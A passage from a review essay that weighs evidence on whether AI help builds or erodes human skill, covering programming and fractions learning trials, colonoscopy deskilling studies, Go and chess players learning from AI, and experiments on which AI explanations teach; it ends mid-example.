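| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
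| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% of developers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. The first and fourth rows are especially interesting because both groups let the AI write their code and differed mainly in whether they then tried to understand it. But two people are far too few to support a conclusion. The developers also chose their own way of working, so the more curious or experienced ones may have asked better questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway.

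The second fractions experiment shows how large that kind of bias can be. Afterwards, people reported how they had used the AI. Those who had access but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the 77% solved by people who never had access, although both groups had practised without help. Taken alone, the other scores would fit the idea that asking for answers does the damage, since people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

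People who did not use the AI can hardly have learned from it. More likely, stronger or more diligent participants chose not to use it, and the three problems in the screening test were too easy to reveal the difference. If such self-selection can produce a 12-point gap, it could also produce the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

Contractor and Reyes had a language model read students' chat logs and separate those who used AI to help them work (49% of users) from those who had it do the work (32%). While the second group had AI, their essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without it, but a week later, when they no longer had it, their essays were no better. On the later knowledge test, however, both groups scored higher than students without AI, the first by 0.29 standard deviations and the second by 0.19. The study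 had too few students to show whether the two groups differed from each other.

The mathematics trial gives stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned classrooms to either a chatbot that would supply answers or a tutor that gave hints. Its result supports the idea that withholding answers prevents harm, but the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the hints because the tutor also had input from teachers.

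#### Saving time or avoiding effort

AI reduced learners' effort in most of these trials, but this did not always reduce learning. In Lira and colleagues' trial, AI users worked less and learned more. How learners use the effort they save may affect their learning more than the reduction in effort does.

Contractor and Reyes's students had a fixed session with little else to do, and their total study time did not change. The AI users spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. Students at home, however, can stop early. A student who learns 20% more per minute with AI but stops after 40 minutes instead of 60 would learn a fifth less in total. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning.

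They also cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI raised homework scores and lowered exam results. The drop in exam results was mainly among students who finished their homework unusually quickly with high marks, which suggests that AI had done it for them. The chess students' shorter training also fits this account.

#### What the AI replaced

The studies may disagree more because of what they compared AI practice with than because of anything about the AI. In the cover-letter trial, people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised at all, so the AI tool only had to do better than an exercise that taught almost nothing.

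Practice without AI was much more useful in the trials that found harm than in the others. People solving fractions saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, and the programmers learned from their errors. In the later puzzle experiment, participants who never asked for help almost doubled the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. An AI that replaces such practice has to teach people far more to leave them equally skilled.

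Contractor and Reyes's trial fits less well. Students without AI learned a lot from ordinary study, improving by about one standard deviation, but students with AI did even better. This is probably because the AI saved them time on drafting essays, while the test covered facts and mechanisms they had read about. In the fractions and programming trials, the AI could do what people would later have to do or understand alone. This explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly, because none of these trials varied how useful the replaced practice was or whether the AI took over the tested step.

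## Do professionals gain or lose skill when they work with AI?

Most people in those trials were learning something new. Professionals already have skills, which working with AI could erode or improve. The best-known evidence of erosion comes from doctors, and the strongest evidence of improvement comes from professional players of the board game Go.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how endoscopists who use such software perform when it is off.

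Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021 for a trial in which it switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before installation with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation so that doctors could get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

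The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A detection rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients has done very well if 30 of them had any, but much less well if 45 did. The rate is still useful, since doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, but it can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer of their patients have them.

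The patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the centres had not recorded why more than a third of the patients were examined.

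The centres' work also changed because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, letting them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. If the change brought in different patients or hurried the doctors, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this an important gap because a shorter inspection can lower the detection rate considerably.

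Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most, one of them by 12 points from 39.7%. A centre that has just had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

When the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had managed alone before the AI arrived, though after adjustment chance could explain the difference. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised 28.4% to 34%. Something therefore seems to have held detection down on AI days too. The doctors may have searched less carefully, which the software can't make up for because it only marks what the camera shows, or the change in patients or pace may have lowered the rate.

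Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials of colonoscopy AI may have exaggerated its benefits by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors whom AI had already made less skilled. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

The study had no comparison group. Endoscopists at centres that never installed the software would have experienced the same winter and the same suspension of screening, so their results would have shown how much of the fall was unrelated to AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a "signal", which suggests a hypothesis but does not confirm it.

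Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the software on other days and may have paid less attention without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something like this, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them look for polyps. They also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, a few months of occasional AI use seems unlikely to have erased skills built up over decades.

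### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was planned in advance and tested doctors after they stopped using AI. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. Each aimed to do at least 100 without AI, then at least 100 with it, then at least 100 without it again.

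The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, whether or not it was an adenoma. The doctors judged the size by eye.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their polyp detection rate still seemed 4 points higher than at the start, but their patients were by then older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps easier to find, and the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for them (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change). The more experienced doctors did not change significantly at any stage. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start,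 five found them more often and two stayed about the same.

These results do not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a final detection rate of roughly 23% to 31%. That range includes a fall of 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, and these doctors might be expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, a flat result could mean that the AI held them back. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, which makes such improvement less likely, but some of their participants may have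 started with only 100. The trial had no group who never had AI, so it cannot show whether the AI held these doctors back.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because of when the doctors were tested. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. An effect on attention might disappear once doctors know they won't have AI's help. Yuichi Mori, a researcher on both studies, told Scientific American in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that more studies are needed to confirm deskilling and that there is no established solution to it.

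The choice of measure could matter too. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. If the doctors there were mainly missing tiny growths, a study that counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more might not detect the same problem. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI. This may be because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

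In a three-year study summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors did not get worse at detecting adenomas without AI after it was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding them improved faster than before. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons unrelated to AI.

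### Automation and customer support

Concern about deskilling goes back at least to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on control rooms. Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite evidence against them. Fortune's report on the Polish study (2025) mentions earlier evidence that people in aviation relied too much on automation, at the expense of safety. But overreliance can cause an accident even if the pilot's skills are intact, so such evidence does not by itself show deskilling.

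A 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, described in Scientific American, gives more direct evidence of skill loss. It looked at accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The software had done those tasks for them, whereas an endoscopist with AI still gets some practice from each colonoscopy by steering the camera, looking at the bowel and deciding what to remove.

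Customer-support workers seem to have gained from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 of them at a firm that introduced an assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. According to Tsipursky, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most. When the assistant stopped working, workers who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the strongest ones.

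This suggests that the assistant had positive teaching value, at least for speed. But the evidence comes from one firm, and an outage is a much weaker test than a randomised trial that assesses people months later.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Unlike endoscopists, professional Go players study with AI between games and then compete without it, so every official game tests their unaided skill. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within two years anyone could download a program stronger than any human.

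Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move KataGo would have made. A smaller difference between the two estimates meant a better grade.

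Move quality barely improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. The analysis accounted for differences between players, so the arrival of stronger newcomers does not easily explain the rise. Players also began to try new ideas earlier in the game. Before AI, the first move that made a game differ from every earlier recorded game tended to score 0.61 lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.09.

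The players could have improved just by memorising the AI's favourite moves. Shin and colleagues made several checks that count against this as the whole explanation:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of those moves rose too.
- Quality rose for moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so there is little to memorise.
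- Players also got better at replying when an opponent had just departed from the AI's preferred line.

The study uses KataGo to rate moves, so it can't detect mistakes that players have picked up from similar programs. It also has no comparison group of professionals who went without AI while others used it. Even so, a sharp rise in move quality after 66 nearly flat years is hard to attribute to anything but AI.

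#### Seeing the moves or seeing the reasons

An earlier paper suggests that players learned little from watching AI play and much more once they could examine its thinking. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. They defined the gap between human and AI on each move as:

gap = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the player's move)

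V is the AI's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the AI's move would leave a 55% chance and the player's move leaves 51%, the gap is 4 points. The average gap was about 3.5 points. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a 13-year-old professional who had confessed to using AI in an online match. Her average gap was 1.0 points in that match and 2.4 in her other matches.

After AlphaGo's victory, players could see which moves it had made, but not why. The gap hardly changed over the next year and a half. In October 2017, the free program Leela Zero came out, followed by similar programs and study tools. They showed the chance of winning after any move and the moves the AI expected to follow. The gap then shrank markedly, mostly in the first 50 moves. It did not visibly shrink between moves 51 and 140, perhaps because positions by then are too complicated and varied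 for general lessons to apply.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players improved because they gained access to the AI's reasoning. But the free programs also let players ask about any position as often as they liked, whereas AlphaGo had given them only a limited set of finished games. Either change could have produced the improvement. They also found that players doing military service, who could not study with the programs, did not improve. This supports the view that the programs were responsible, although these players probably had less time for Go in general. The finding does not show which feature of the programs helped.

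#### More complicated games

Professionals now also play more complicated games. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension", or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end of the game, then added a stone at random and noted which groups of stones and contested areas shifted together. Repeating this many times produced a network in which stronger links mean closer dependence. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of link strengths, which grows when many parts of the board are tightly linked at once.

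Tension in professional Go games was steady from 1980 to 2007 and began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its old level and close to that of AI programs. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise began soon after the first programs to use a new search method, but no program had yet beaten a top professional, so it is unclear how much top professionals could have learned from those programs.

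Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. Beginners have the highest tension of any human players because they get into messy local fights, and their tension falls as they improve. In balanced positions, people's error rates also rise through the later middle game as fights accumulate, while those of AI programs stay low. The paper is good evidence that professionals have changed their style since 2016, but weaker evidence for its title's claim that AI taught them to handle complexity.

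### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go players had to work out for themselves what to learn from the AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to top players. AlphaZero had learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strengths disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something that it had learned late in training. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and picks one. The researchers looked for a pattern in its internal activity that was stronger throughout the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. In symbols, they found the vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values such that:

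*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step

Here *z*⁺ is the network's internal activity along the chosen continuation, and *z*⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. Keeping *v* small in this sense pushes most of its entries to zero, which helps exclude irrelevant information. Each such vector is a candidate "concept". For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Most candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. First they checked whether a concept could be taught to another AI. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this training improved the earlier version more than training on random positions did. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then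 kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27% of the remainder.

Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

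| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They did not learn every concept. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle on the same theme afterwards. In their notes on the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one, which suggests that they understood more than their scores show.

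The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised on other positions, although the researchers had made that comparison for the AI student. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could therefore have come from warming up, from easier puzzles in the second test, or from a general feel for the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. The researchers also do not report a later test. The result makes it plausible that experts can learn from a far stronger AI, but it gives little idea of how much they learn or how long they remember it.

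### Why the professions might differ

Go players get much better feedback than endoscopists. A player can review a finished game with the AI and see how each move affected their chance of winning. An endoscopist can have a laboratory examine a growth they removed, but will rarely hear about one they overlooked. Customer-support workers are somewhere in between, since they see how the customer reacts. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback may be why the support workers kept some of their gains, while students who had copied answers from a chatbot did not. He presents this as a hypothesis, because neither study varied the feedback people got.

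Chess players also have time to study. They can spend an afternoon on one position, while an endoscopist who sees a mark appear on live video has to carry on with the examination. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time and think that more time might have helped, but they did not test this.

Motivation is another possible cause. A professional Go player has to compete without AI and can lose prize money by playing badly, whereas a Polish endoscopist on a day without AI knew that it would soon be back. Budzyń and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in detection to reduced motivation and focus, but they measured neither.

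There is slightly more evidence that seeing the AI's reasoning matters, because the Go programs that showed their calculations came out later than AlphaGo's games. The colonoscopy software marks a spot without giving a reason. No one has tested whether endoscopists who get reasons later do better without AI than those who get only marks.

Less experienced professionals seem to benefit more from AI while they are using it. Newer customer-support workers and less experienced endoscopists gained more than their senior colleagues. Only the customer-support workers clearly kept any of the gain without AI, so being new to a job does not guarantee that the benefit will last.

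None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to different kinds of feedback, study time, incentives or access to reasoning. The closest experiment is the 12-week chess trial, in which students learned less when they could get AI help on demand. Control over the timing of help may also matter for professionals. For colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work one period with AI and one without, in random order.

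## When do an AI's explanations teach?

Go players improved once they could see an AI's reasoning, but too much else changed at the same time to credit the reasoning alone. Experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation by changing what people see and when they see it, then testing them without help. Much of this work builds on *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022), which studied incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up while trying to do something else.

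### The nutrition experiments

Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Everyone answered three questions on each of eight facts, with all 24 questions in random order. The first question on a fact tested what the person already knew, and the second came with some form of help. The third came without help and tested whether the person could now apply the fact to other meals.

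Each person received three forms of help, on different facts. For some facts, people answered and then learned only whether they were right. For others, they also got a short explanation ("Avocados are a significant source of fat"). For the rest, they had an AI called the Meal Assistant and did not learn whether their answers were right. The researchers said the Meal Assistant was right most of the time, but they had simulated it and it was always right.

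Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as normalised change, the share of the possible gain or loss that actually occurred:

c = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the score rose

c = (after − before) / before if the score fell

"Before" is the share of first questions a person got right. "After" is the share of second questions they got right when measuring the immediate benefit, and the share of third questions they got right when measuring learning. If the score stayed the same, c is 0. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has made half of the possible improvement, so c is 0.5.

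Luck alone can make this measure positive. A person tested on two facts scores +1 for going from one right answer to two, but only −0.5 for going from two to one. If people are right more often than not, their average score will tend to be positive even if they learn nothing. The useful figure is therefore the difference between the score with the AI and the score with simple right-or-wrong feedback.

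There were three experiments, each with a different version of the Meal Assistant:

| What the AI gave | Immediate benefit: AI | Immediate benefit: right/wrong only | Learning: AI | Learning: right/wrong only | Learning: right/wrong plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
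| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In the first experiment, the AI named the better meal and explained why. People made better choices with this help, but learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right. In the second, people chose a meal, saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answer. This was expected to make them think harder about the advice. Their final answers improved, but again they learned nothing extra.

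In the third experiment, the AI gave only the explanation, and people had to work out for themselves which meal it supported. This improved their immediate choices and their later unaided answers, and the result replicated with new participants. The idea came partly from research on navigation. People whose map showed only their location found their way as well as people who also had arrows showing where to turn, and they learned more about the area.

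Each version was tested in a separate experiment, so the explanation-only version was never compared directly with the other two. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid. The replication used only volunteers, so this difference probably doesn't explain the result. The layout also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the others. Gajos and Mamykina think this mattered little, since people learned from explanations given as feedback without any arrows.

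Other limits matter more for real advisors. The AI never gave a wrong explanation. The typical paid participant finished the session in six minutes, so the experiments can't show whether the learning lasts. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanation-only version (0.388) than people who don't (0.255).

### Giving evidence or questions instead of an answer

Gajos and Mamykina hid the AI's recommendation but still showed only the reasons in its favour. In Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the person picks the options to consider, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each one, without necessarily recommending any. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach and suggests evaluative AI for fields such as medicine and law, where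 the extra effort may be worthwhile.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The AI measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price band:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | this band) / P(feature | the other bands) ]

Good construction has a positive weight for "high" if it is twice as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, and an equally large negative weight if it is half as common.

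One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence on that price band. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence on all three bands, also without a recommendation. The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
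| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, no recommendation | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three bands | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence people expressed and what turned out to be true, so lower scores are better. People who saw the evidence on all three bands scored slightly but significantly better than the others.

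The second group's results show how hiding a recommendation can fail. In a smaller follow-up, people explained their choices, and their answers suggest that they often ignored the evidence because they couldn't tell which price it supported. The nutrition explanations avoided this problem because anyone comparing the fat in two meals can see what a remark about avocados implies.

Using an AI that is wrong half the time also gives an advantage to any design that makes people follow it less. If the rates in the table held for more accurate AIs, showing the recommendation would lead to fewer total mistakes of the two kinds once the AI judged more than about three-quarters of houses correctly.

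A second test of evaluative AI found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People who could press buttons to see evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score of the five groups, at 0.230. People without AI scored 0.200, and those who saw only a recommendation scored 0.173. With just four judgments per person, chance could explain these differences. The AI alone scored 0.178, so it could do little to improve the estimates of people who were already nearly as accurate.

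Only 63% of the people with buttons opened the evidence in every round. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, these people mentioned 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. They may have relied on the AI to weigh some of the characteristics, even though it never gave them an answer.

An AI can also turn its explanation into a question, for example by asking the user whether a conclusion follows from an argument instead of explaining why it doesn't. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this with 204 people who were judging the logic of socially divisive statements. Questions helped people spot flawed statements better than ordinary explanations from an always-correct AI or no feedback did. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that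 people who got questions wanted more information before making up their minds. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the method as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

All these results concern the accuracy of judgments that people made with the AI's help, so we can't tell from them whether someone who has spent a month answering an AI's questions would start to ask those questions unprompted.

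### Contrasting the AI's answer with a likely mistake

A doctor who favours one drug and sees an AI recommend another will probably want to know why the first is worse, which a list of the second drug's merits may not explain. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that predicts which wrong answer a person is likely to have in mind and explains why the AI's answer is better (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2025).

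Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. The system scores each exercise as follows:

score = **w** · **g**(person, exercise)

Here **g** is a list of numbers describing how well the exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and **w** gives the importance of each. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's rankings and another from choices that ordinary people had made without help. The system then works in three steps:

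1. It finds the exercise that scores highest on the ordinary people's weights, leaving out the AI's own choice. This is the predicted mistake.
2. It compares the two exercises on the expert's weights and keeps only the points on which they differ.
3. A language model, GPT-4, turns those points into a short explanation.

One fictional character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates, and the system predicts that many people would choose resistance training. The explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary one-sided explanation also mentions that pilates is gentle and that Natalie could do it indoors with a group.

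The 628 participants did five tasks alone, then 14 practice tasks, then five more alone. The AI was right on about 71% of the practice tasks.

| What people had during practice | Later unaided accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, after they gave it | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

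These figures adjust for how well people did at the start. The 8-point gap between the predicted-mistake group and the one-sided group was statistically significant (p = 0.02). During practice, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 56% and 58%. The AI's accuracy was the same for both groups, so the explanations changed its teaching value without detectably changing aided accuracy.

The contrasts did not make people better at catching the AI's errors. Both groups accepted 58% of its wrong recommendations. On tasks where the AI was wrong, people with any form of AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI. In those cases, the recommendation and the predicted mistake were both wrong, so the explanation compared two bad choices.

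The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% with AI help but not people who scored that low without it, which may have widened the gap. The one-sided group's 7-point lead over the no-AI group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that ordinary explanations teach nothing.

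With the predicted-mistake contrasts, people who readily weigh opposing views ended up at 52% and others at 42%. Learning did not correlate with how competent people felt. As in the nutrition experiments, the final test came straight after practice.

### A month of persuasive conversations

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, ran a longer study, with 67 participants and three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged whether headline-image pairs were real or fake. They discussed each pair with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged the pair again. At the end of each session, they judged new pairs alone.

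The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 points on the pairs people discussed. The best measure of whether any skill lasted is accuracy at the start of a session, two weeks after people had last used the chatbot. By week 4, this was 6.8 points lower than at week 0, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The fall could be due to chance, but the interval suggests that any improvement was small.

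Accuracy on the new pairs at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points over the month, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of sessions fell less, so Rani and colleagues suspect that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains part of the end-of-session drop.

The study had no group that judged the news for a month without AI, as its authors acknowledge. Performance may have declined because the later pairs were harder or because people lost interest. If people would have declined even more without the chatbot, it had positive teaching value. The study shows that a month of these conversations produced no visible improvement, but it doesn't show that they damaged anyone's skill.

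Eighteen of the 67 participants nevertheless moved from scepticism about the chatbot to confidence in it. One complained at first that the chatbot had cited no sources, but said a month later that it had taught them to cross-check. Persuasion is a poor sign of learning, since Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found an AI's deceptive explanations more persuasive than its honest ones.

There is also weak evidence that guiding questions help people learn. Where the chatbot asked them, people tended to be slightly worse at spotting fakes during the conversation (r = −0.18, which could be chance) but better at spotting new ones afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). However, the researchers examined about 20 conversational strategies at three points in the session, so a few correlations this strong would be expected by chance. Guiding questions were even more strongly related to accuracy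 before the conversation (r = 0.46). The chatbot adapted to people's first answers, so it may have asked more questions and made fewer corrections when people were already good at spotting fakes.

### What does the teaching?

An AI can teach without withholding its recommendation, although withholding helped in the nutrition experiments. Buçinca and colleagues' AI always gave a recommendation, and people still learned. The nutrition participants also learned well when they answered first and then got feedback with an explanation, and with only two meals to choose from, "Not quite" revealed the right answer. Withholding can even lead people to ignore the explanation, as it did in Le and colleagues' second group. It may have helped in the nutrition task because people had to read the AI's explanation to get any benefit from the AI.

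Effort alone doesn't explain the results either. In the second nutrition experiment, having to answer first produced no extra learning. Buçinca and colleagues' participants reported similar mental demand in every group, including the one that learned most, although a single question is a crude measure of effort. In Lira and colleagues' cover-letter study, people who only read a good example did as well as people who practised with the AI. The type of effort may matter more than the amount. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first makes people think about what they already know but doesn't make them combine it with what the AI tells them.

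A comparison within the second nutrition experiment is harder to explain. In both conditions, the same people answered first and were then shown the right answer with the same sort of explanation. Learning was 0.354 when the explanation came as feedback and 0.121 when it came from the Meal Assistant. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to optional advice, or may take an AI's explanation less seriously than a human expert's. People also knew that the feedback was correct, while the Meal Assistant might have been wrong. An advisor in a clinic has the same disadvantage, because it must usually explain its advice before anyone knows the right answer.

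The remaining possibility is that explanations teach when they address the mistake a person is inclined to make. Later accuracy was 39% with one-sided explanations, 41% with contrasts to a random exercise and 47% with contrasts to the person's predicted mistake. At face value, most of the gain came from choosing the right mistake to discuss, and little from the contrast itself. But the difference between random and predicted contrasts could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Many of the random exercises were also sensible choices, which may have made the difference smaller than it would be in a task such as choosing a medical treatment.

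Contrasts with a person's own answer fit their thinking most closely, but the group that got them reached only 43%, which suggests that a close fit isn't the only thing that matters. However, people in this group who agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw a predicted mistake before deciding.

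None of these experiments varied the recommendation and the contrast independently. Buçinca and colleagues suggest a design that could help separate their effects. The AI would point out a consideration the person may have missed, such as Natalie's flexibility, without recommending an exercise.

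## Can an advisor that is often wrong still teach?

An advisor's recommendation and the reason it gives can be right or wrong independently, so an advisor with poor recommendations could still teach a good rule. Suppose a trainee has to decide whether each of 100 growths on a set of scans is a tumour. Half are. The tumours all have ragged edges and the harmless growths all have smooth ones, but the trainee doesn't know this.

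Two invented advisors offer help:

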